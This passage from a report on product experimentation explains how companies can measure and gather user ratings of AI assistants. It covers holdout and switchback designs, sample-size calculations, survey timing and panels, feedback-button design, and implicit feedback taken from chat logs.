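Spillover can also make an effect look too large. *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (Offer-Westort and Dimmery, 2021) compares two ways of testing video-player settings at Facebook. One experiment gave all of a user's videos the same setting, and the other assigned a setting to each video separately. Compared with assigning by user, assigning by video produced standard errors about a third as large, but estimated effects about 1.5 times as large.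 The likely reason is that videos in one session share an internet connection, so a setting that uses a lot of data works better when neighboring videos use less.

A user's sessions are related because the person's patience and memory carry over between them. Offer-Westort and Dimmery suggest narrowing down many options by randomizing units within clusters, then confirming the best option with an experiment that gives everything in a cluster the same treatment. If each user is a cluster of sessions, a company could compare wordings of a rating request by randomizing sessions, then test the chosen wording by randomizing users.

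### Repeated randomization

Sometimes a company wants to know the effect of a single request. A micro-randomized trial measures these short-term effects by repeatedly assigning treatments to the same person at random. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes an app that sent people one of two kinds of planning prompt each evening, each with a probability of 0.25, or no prompt, with a probability of 0.5. If a company also records how many requests each user has already had, it can check whether the tenth request has a different effect from the first.

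Another trial in that paper came close to testing the effect of requests. An app asked young people to complete a daily survey about their feelings and experiences. It sent a meme or GIF after randomly chosen completed surveys, as a reward to keep people answering. Because the survey was due every day, the trial could test the effect of the reward but not the effect of asking.

A product that shows its survey at random, as Claude Code does, already produces most of the data for a randomized trial of the survey's effect, provided it also records eligible sessions in which no survey appeared. But if the survey appears in only one in 200 eligible sessions, the trial needs about 50 times as many sessions as an even split would for the same precision.

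If a company can't treat users differently, it can turn requests on and off for everyone, which is called a switchback experiment. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) reports that these experiments are much less efficient when there is carryover, meaning that the effect of one period lasts into the next. Halving the error takes four times as long without carryover, but eight times as long with it if the design is standard. Discarding the data from the start of each period, while the earlier effect wears off, brings the figure back close to four. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives a method for finding how long carryover lasts by running a series of these experiments.

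*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that these experiments can produce many observations from few independent assignments. A large number of sessions can therefore make the results seem more precise than they are. A company that chooses at random each week whether to ask for ratings has only 12 assignments after 12 weeks, even if it records millions of sessions. Discarding data helps only if the effect of a request fades. If one request permanently makes someone distrust the product, that person's later sessions can't show what would have happened without it.

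### How many users the experiment needs

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The true effect then has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to count as significant, plus 0.84 to get there 80% of the time. For two equal groups and an effect of d standard deviations, this gives:

users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

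The table applies this to effects in the range that reviews of the question-behavior effect found.

| Effect (d) | Users per group | Total users | Total for an interaction of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 272 | 544 | 2,176 |
| 0.09 | 1,936 | 3,872 | 15,488 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 12,544 | 50,176 |

For yes-or-no outcomes, calculating the sample size directly from percentages is safer because converting them to d is approximate. Detecting a rise in the return rate from 60% to 62% takes about 9,300 users per group, so the earlier example with 10,000 in each was barely large enough. Unequal groups need more users in total, and a 10% holdout needs about 2.8 times as many as an even split.

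An interaction is harder to detect because it combines four uncertain averages instead of two. Suppose N users are split evenly among four groups, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The average effect of the request compares two halves of the users, while the interaction compares four quarters:

standard error of the average effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

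The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the overall effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of users, so halving it takes four times as many users. Simulations in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* found the same factor of four for an interaction as large as the overall effect. They also showed that testing each subgroup separately often suggests the wrong kind of difference. A significant effect for version B but not for version A doesn't show that requests harm only B, so a company should test the interaction directly.

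Interactions are often smaller than average effects. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that if an interaction is half as large as the average effect, an experiment with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect the interaction. Estimates that reach significance overstate the true interaction more than threefold on average.

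The invented two-by-two example is unusually favorable because the interaction of −4 points is larger than the average effect of −3. Detecting the interaction still takes about 17,000 users in total, compared with about 7,400 for the average effect. To prove that the ranking reverses, the company must also show that version B is better without requests, and detecting that 1-point lead takes about 33,000 users in each of the two groups without requests.

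Running the experiment longer is a poor substitute for adding users when the outcome is whether people return. Li and Yu averaged 500 YouTube experiments and found that after 14 days, the confidence interval for daily active users was only 24% narrower than after one day. With a new sample of users every day, it would have been 73% narrower. People who visited often last week tend to visit often this week, so extra days with the same people add little information. Their formula is:

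interval width after T days / width after one day = √(1/T + ρ(T − 1)/T)

Here ρ is the correlation between the same user's results on different days. The YouTube figure implies a ρ of about 0.55. At that value, even an endless experiment would narrow the interval by only about 26%. Data on each user's activity before the experiment can narrow it further.

A longer experiment would still help show whether the effect changes over time. Li and Yu assume that it stays constant, but users may get used to requests or grow tired of them. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) treats such changes as learning that depends on how long a user has had the treatment. A company could start sending requests to a second random group eight weeks after the first. Comparing the two groups on the same day would separate the effect of longer exposure from the effects of the season or a model update.

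Experiments on business customers can need even more users. According to *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021), users under the same contract typically must have the same features, so the company has to assign whole customers at random. Colleagues tend to behave alike, so 50 people at one firm provide less information than 50 strangers. If the correlation between colleagues is 0.05, assigning groups of 50 requires about 3.5 times as many users as assigning people individually.

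### The MERIT guidance

Health researchers have written guidance on this problem. *Reducing bias in trials from reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) describes MERIT (Measurement Reactions in Trials), a project that examined 43 studies of how questionnaires and interviews affect behavior and consulted 40 experts. At a two-day workshop, 23 experts then produced 14 recommendations, which two British public research funders endorsed. The studies gave inconsistent results, so the recommendations rest partly on the experts' judgment.

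Several apply to software with little change:

| MERIT recommendation | Equivalent for an AI product |
|---|---|
| Use identical measurement in all groups | Send users of both model versions the same requests on the same schedule |
| Use data from routine practice where possible | Judge outcomes from the product's ordinary logs |
| Limit the burden of measurement | Send long surveys to a random sample of users only |
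| Avoid measurements that resemble the treatment | Don't ask users whether they checked an answer while testing a feature that reminds them to check |
| Consider how people use measurement for their own aims | Find out whether users rate answers to get different ones in future |
| Plan the analysis of reactions in advance | Choose the outcome and the test for an interaction before the experiment starts |

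In a request holdout, the request is the treatment, so withholding it from one group doesn't break the rule about identical measurement. That rule applies to the outcomes, which the company must record in the same way for both groups.

Other recommendations need more adaptation. In a health trial, staff can pass on what participants tell them about their reactions to being measured. A software company has no such conversations, but it could search support messages and forum posts for complaints about rating requests. MERIT also suggests hiding some measurements. People who wore sealed pedometers that researchers described as "posture monitors" did not walk more, unlike people who could read their step counts. A company can't hide a rating request, but it can avoid telling users which group they are in.

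French and colleagues recommend the Solomon design only when several warning signs suggest a serious problem. Their list includes repeated measurement, self-reports and short follow-up, which are common with rating requests, as well as burdensome tasks and laboratory settings, which are not. The cost of recruiting extra groups is a good reason for caution in a health trial, but it matters less to a company that can automatically assign its millions of users to groups.

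The guidance also notes that the first one or two measurements of blood pressure, anxiety or step counts can cause especially strong reactions, so some researchers collect several at the start and don't use them all. An AI company could check whether people's first ratings differ from their later ones, looking only at users who gave several ratings so that a change in who answers doesn't affect the result.

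French and colleagues also say that the bias is often small enough to ignore and that precautions should be proportionate. Identical requests may be enough for a company comparing two similar models. A company that plans to train on the ratings or ask for them very often has more reason to run the full two-by-two experiment.

### What a holdout cannot reveal

A holdout measures the average effect of being asked for a rating. It can also show whether heavy and light users react differently, if the company knew beforehand which users were which. It can't identify which users the request annoyed, because nobody is in both groups at once. It also can't isolate the effect of answering without assuming that the request has no effect on people who ignore it.

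If the company trains a single model on the ratings and uses it for everyone, requests to one group also change the answers the other group receives. The holdout then measures only how seeing requests affects users, and misses any harm that training on the ratings does to everyone. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes this problem for recommendation algorithms that learn from each other's users. Training a separate model for each group on only that group's data would solve it, but according to the paper this is often infeasible.

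The largest unknown is how satisfied people who never rate are when nobody asks them. If 100 of 10,000 holdout users volunteer a rating, the company still doesn't know what the other 9,900 think. Their behavior is only a partial guide, since someone may dislike an assistant but keep using it because their employer requires it. A survey would only show how they respond when asked.

Some of these people will leave before any survey can reach them. Xiu and colleagues calculated that if 60% of an assistant's users are satisfied and the others are 30 percentage points less likely to stay active, a survey of active users will show 68% satisfied. A holdout can show how many people left in each group, but not how satisfied they were.

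LinkedIn's surveys show how much a score can depend on the people who don't answer. About 0.6% of members responded to its in-app surveys. In the United States, active job seekers were six times as likely to respond as other members, and their net promoter score was 22 points higher. This score is the percentage of people who are very likely to recommend a product minus the percentage who are unlikely to. Adjusting for job seeking and activity lowered the U.S. score by about 6.5 points. Duan and colleagues say they don't know how much bias remained and couldn't find out without another way to reach the people who hadn't responded.

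## Choosing when, whom and how to ask

A company that wants ratings has to decide how often and when to ask, what wording and buttons to use, and how much to tell users about the effect their answers will have. Each choice affects how much the company learns and how much the request disturbs users. More requests usually bring in more ratings and more interruptions, but some choices change the ratings without making them more informative.

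### Timing

Online shops often ask for a review as soon as possible, while the customer still remembers the purchase. In *Ask for Reviews at the Right Time* (2023), Jung, Ryu and colleagues tested the timing of review reminders in two field experiments. A reminder the next day made customers less likely to post a review, while one after 13 days made them more likely to, according to the researchers' summary in Harvard Business Review, *When Is the Best Time to Ask Customers for a Review?* (2023). They suggest that an early reminder can feel like pressure, whereas a late one reaches people who have forgotten about reviewing. Timing changed how specific the reviews were but hardly affected their ratings, tone or length, according to *Ask for customer reviews at the right time* (2023).

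An AI product can't copy the 13-day delay, because few people remember a particular chatbot answer two weeks later. But a question that interrupts someone in the middle of a task could create the same pressure. Waiting until the task is finished avoids the interruption, but it misses people who gave up earlier and makes it unclear which answer the rating refers to.

Ratings also vary with the day of the week. In *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews*, Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues (2025) analyzed almost 400 million reviews from 33 platforms and found that weekend ratings averaged 0.04 stars lower. The main reason seems to be that different people write on weekends. People who reviewed only on weekends gave ratings about 0.05 stars lower than people who reviewed only on weekdays, while people who did both rated about 0.03 stars lower on weekends.

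To test whether the day of a request matters, the researchers recruited 1,000 online survey takers and invited a random half to write reviews on a Wednesday and the other half on a Saturday. They got usable answers from 380 of the Wednesday group and 281 of the Saturday group. The average ratings were 4.12 and 4.07, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). In a second experiment, a software review site emailed 12,500 users, half on each day, but only 70 responded. The Saturday ratings were again lower, but not significantly (p = 0.41). The day changed how many people answered, but the experiments were too small to show that it changed the ratings.

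Bayerl and colleagues advise businesses to ask for reviews on weekdays to avoid the more negative weekend reviewers. That makes sense for a hotel that wants a good public score. But a company trying to find out how well its model works should spread its requests over the week in proportion to use, since skipping weekends would leave out some of its less satisfied users. It also shouldn't compare a version it surveyed on Saturday with one it surveyed on Wednesday.

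### Asking everyone rarely or a few people often

A company can use the same number of requests to ask all its users occasionally or a small random panel constantly. Suppose it has 100,000 users, each with 20 sessions a month, and wants to send 20,000 requests a month. Assume panel members answer more often because they know they are on the panel.

| | Everyone, rarely | Panel, often |
|---|---|---|
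| Chance of a request in a session | 1 in 100 | Every session |
| Users who see a request in a given month | About 18,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of requests answered | 10% | 50% |
| Ratings a month | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The panel produces five times as many ratings, but they come from fewer people, and one person's ratings tend to be alike. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, the ratings are worth only this many from separate people:

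equivalent number of ratings = number of ratings / (1 + (ratings per person − 1) × ρ)

With ten ratings per person and a ρ of 0.4, the panel's 10,000 ratings provide about as much information as 2,200 independent ones. The two designs therefore measure the level of satisfaction with about equal precision.

The panel measures change much better than the rare survey does. When the same people rate in March and April, lasting differences between harsh and generous raters cancel out. If each person's ratings are as similar across months as within a month, the panel's standard error for a month-to-month change is about a third of the rare survey's.

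The two designs estimate different things, however. Asking everyone, but rarely, estimates how people rate the product when they have hardly ever been asked, which is close to how most of them use it. The weakness of this design is response selection, because nine out of ten people don't answer and the company knows little about why. If the company picks sessions at random, heavy users also count for more. Someone with 40 sessions a month gets, on average, ten times as many requests as someone with four. Weighting each rating by the inverse of that person's number of sessions corrects for this.

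A panel estimates how people rate a product when they expect a question after every session. Members may get bored, look for faults or drop out, and the company could mistake any of these for a change in its model. In the Honeycutt experiments, people's estimates of a system's accuracy drifted over three rounds although the accuracy was constant. Replacing some of the panel every month helps the company detect these effects. If new and long-standing members rate the same model differently in the same month, the likely causes are repeated questions or members dropping out.

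A panel can reduce response selection if its members feel some obligation to answer. The survey takers in the Wednesday and Saturday experiment had agreed to a second survey, and 76% and 56% of them gave usable answers, compared with 0.6% of the people who got the review site's email. But they already took surveys, and their high response rate is no evidence about people who would have refused to join. The company needs to invite people at random and record how many decline.

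Which design does less harm depends on how users' reactions build up over repeated requests. If the first request causes most of the harm, for instance by making someone suspicious about privacy, it is better to confine requests to a panel of 1,000 people. If the harm comes mainly from repetition, it is better to spread requests across all users. A company can find out by comparing the panel's return rate with that of the other 99,000 users, who serve as a request holdout if it asks them nothing. Asking everyone also produces training data that covers more kinds of tasks, whereas with a panel the habits of 1% of users would shape the model for everyone.

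### Buttons, forms and wording

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study by eBay and researchers in Berkeley, gives the most detailed guidance on how to ask. The team compared the feedback tools of 32 AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. Twenty-four eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, scored some of these tools on 11 aspects of usability. The team then built a prototype and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers use it in one-hour interviews.

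Their main recommendations are:

- Use thumbs icons, visible without hovering and placed directly below the output. Participants mostly preferred thumbs to stars, which one described as having "too many shades of gray".
- After either thumb, offer six to eight ready-made reasons, "Other" and a text box, and make them all clearly optional. People who think they have to explain themselves may close the form without sending even the thumb.
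- Name the thing to rate. Even with a single generated item on the screen, participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to that item or to the whole feature.
- Provide a separate way to report serious problems. Some participants who imagined a harmful answer ignored the thumbs, which they took for a simple vote, and looked for another way to report it.
- Thank users, tell them how they benefit, and explain who will see their feedback and what it is for.

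The study tested usability and didn't measure whether requests change later behavior. The researchers paid participants $50 to imagine a problem and show how they would report it, so the interviews can't show how many people would respond in ordinary use or whether they would come back. Some participants said the prototype made them more confident that eBay listened to its users, but they said this to an interviewer just after trying it.

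Some of the advice would reduce the distortions described earlier. Most of the products asked for more detail after a thumbs-down than after a thumbs-up, which makes complaining more work than praising. Offering the same optional form after both removes that difference. Labeling the rating as applying to one answer makes people with the same opinion less likely to give different ratings because they are rating different things.

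Frik and colleagues' advice to emphasize benefits to users, such as better or more personal recommendations, is riskier. In the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues, people who expected personal recommendations rated more songs, but probably in part to steer the algorithm. A warm tone could also affect responses, as opening a survey with praise may. A company can still use such wording, but should keep it the same for every version it compares and expect the score to shift when the wording changes.

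### Making some ratings slower to give

The effort each option takes can change ratings even when everyone has to give one. Piki is a music app that plays 30-second clips and repeats each clip until the user chooses "dislike", "like" or "super-like". Some people tapped "like" on everything, and the app pays some users for rating. In February 2021, Piki began making users wait 3 seconds before they could choose "dislike", 6 seconds for "like" and 12 seconds for "super-like".

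Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, compared the six months before this change with the six months after. The share of users who liked every song fell from about 10% to about 3%, and dislikes became more common. In a model that predicted each rating, the weight on other people's average rating of the song rose from 0.065 to 0.114, while the weight on the user's own average stayed near 0.28. Ratings therefore depended a little more on the song than before, but they still depended more on the user.

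Other things may have changed over that year, so the randomized trial that followed is better evidence. It made the like button available after 3, 6 or 9 seconds and did not change the delays on the other two buttons. People used the like button less the longer they had to wait. They tended to switch to super-likes rather than to dislikes, presumably because someone who has already waited 9 seconds loses little by waiting 3 more. Individual ratings again depended slightly more on the song when the delay was longest, but when the researchers averaged many ratings of each song, they found no significant difference between the groups.

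Since rating was compulsory, differences in who chose to rate can't explain much of this effect. The delays either changed what people reported or made them listen long enough to form a different opinion. A chatbot couldn't safely delay its rating buttons, because users can ignore a rating request and many would do so rather than wait, leaving missing ratings in place of careless ones. Delaying only the thumbs-up would just lower the score.

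### Telling users what their answer will do

Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined did not explain on screen what would happen to a rating. Any explanation usually appeared only after the user had clicked a thumb, and in some cases after the product had already sent the vote. Many interview participants expected a thumbs-down to include the AI's answer and the exchange that led to it. Only two mentioned that it might also include other data, such as their location or purchase history.

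Explaining what happens to a rating can affect both who answers and how. People who learn that clicking a thumb sends the whole conversation may stop doing it when the conversation is private, and people who learn that it trains a model may rate strategically. Leaving this unexplained also has effects, as with the Claude Code user who suspected a privacy loophole. A short notice seems to do little harm. In the interviews, reading one didn't change how most participants felt about giving feedback, though some said they would probably never read it in real life. Users also need this information to make a real choice about their data, which is a reason to provide it even if it means fewer ratings. Frik and colleagues recommend a brief privacy notice next to the submit button, with a link to a page about feedback alone rather than to the general privacy policy.

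### Getting more than a thumb

A thumbs-down doesn't identify what was wrong. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, studied why people so rarely explain, looking at the corrections they type to a chatbot during a conversation. From 16 interviews they identified four barriers:

- Common ground: the chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user starts again or gives up.
- Verifiability: checking whether an answer is right, or whether the chatbot has followed a correction, takes too much work.
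- Communication: users know something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
- Informativeness: the chatbot does too much or too little, and the user replies with something as short as "try again".

They then built FeedbackGPT, a chat program with tools to lower these barriers. Users could comment on highlighted passages, undo a step, compare two answers side by side, or open a panel where the model generated questions to help make a vague complaint specific. Twenty people each did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT, in random order, spending at least 20 minutes on each.

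| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded | 78% | 85% (not significant) |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |
| Satisfaction with the result, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 (not significant) |

People gave more useful feedback, but they were not significantly happier with the result and did not feel more productive. Several described extra mental effort, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. The experiment was small, and participants had to keep working for 20 minutes, so it can't show how many people would use these tools if they were free to ignore them. The program also added highlighted passages to the user's message, which may account for part of the increase in length.

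These tools seem best suited to people who already want to correct something, because the correction immediately improves their own work. Showing everyone the same panel after a thumbs-down would turn it into a feedback request that takes much more effort than a tap.

### Reading feedback from the conversation

A company can also get feedback without asking for it. When a user writes "No, I meant the other file," the message shows that the last answer failed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied how to extract this implicit feedback from two public collections of chats. They classified each user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and how to correct it, or asking for missing information.

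In the 109 conversations that the researchers labeled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. But estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on the definition. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis that found feedback in only about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations.

Labeling a large collection of messages requires a model, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models would probably do better, but errors like these can bias a comparison between versions of an assistant if one version prompts complaints that are easier to recognize.

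Praise was a poor guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. The researchers therefore focused on negative feedback. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, using either the complaint as well or the original request alone, and trained two small models on the rewrites. The table shows the scores for training on WildChat, the collection closer to everyday use.

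| Model and test | Rewrites without the complaint | Rewrites with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, short questions | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, short questions | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, long and complex questions | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, long and complex questions | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Seeing the complaints helped on short questions and hurt on long ones, possibly because complaints often reveal wishes that the original request left out. Training on the improved answer teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may help with a vague question but make its answers worse when the instructions are already detailed.

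In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that the feedback is more useful than such results suggest and that the usual way of scoring answers hides its value. They had a large and a small model revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. In real chats, the large model fixed 89% of the problems with feedback and 70% without it, while the small model fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without it.

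They also planted errors in good answers, to see how much different kinds of feedback help:

| What the feedback contained | Large model fixed the error | Small model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86% | 49% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What was wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The second row is roughly what a thumbs-down provides. It helped, but much less than a correction did, especially for the small model.

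Next, another model judged which of the two revisions was better. In the real chats where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. In further tests with the planted errors, models were worse at judging answers to questions where they couldn't correct the error on their own. A model that can't detect an error can't credit a revision for fixing it, so a company that relies only on a model's judgment will miss some of what its users notice.

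This doesn't fully answer Liu and colleagues, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but didn't train a model. The same blind spot may still have hidden some benefit in Liu and colleagues' results, since they also used a model to score their trained models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' count of fixed problems is also less certain for real chats than for planted errors. A model decided whether each revision had dealt with the feedback, which favors the revision written with the feedback in view, and its decisions agreed only weakly with human annotators'.

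### Selection and reactivity without a request

Inferring feedback from what users do avoids interrupting them, but the sample is still self-selected. People who complain to a chatbot think it is worth another try. Many of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed instead restarted the conversation, switched to another tool or finished the work themselves. One said they stop attempting a kind of task once they learn it takes seven prompts.

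Suppose 200 of 1,000 conversations fail and half of those users rephrase their request. Counting rephrased requests as failures would give a failure rate of 10%, when the true rate is 20%. If users later learn that rephrasing seldom works and only a quarter rephrase after a failure, the measured rate drops to 5% although the assistant fails as often as before. Counting people who leave without responding as dissatisfied doesn't solve this, since people also leave when they have what they need.

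Implicit feedback can also change once users know that the company reads it. They may write more annoyed replies if they believe these will train the model, or write less freely if they dislike being monitored. The evidence is indirect. In the music-player experiment, telling people that listening time mattered did not significantly change how long they listened, but those who expected personal recommendations skipped more songs. Keeping the practice secret would prevent such reactions, but it would withhold something users may want to know before they type.

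A company can check how it interprets its logs by asking for ratings in a small random sample of conversations, such as 1%. Comparing those ratings with what it would have inferred from the logs before the request appeared shows when a user's silence tends to mean success and when it tends to mean failure, at least among people who answer. Repeating the check after each new model would show whether the same behavior still means the same thing.
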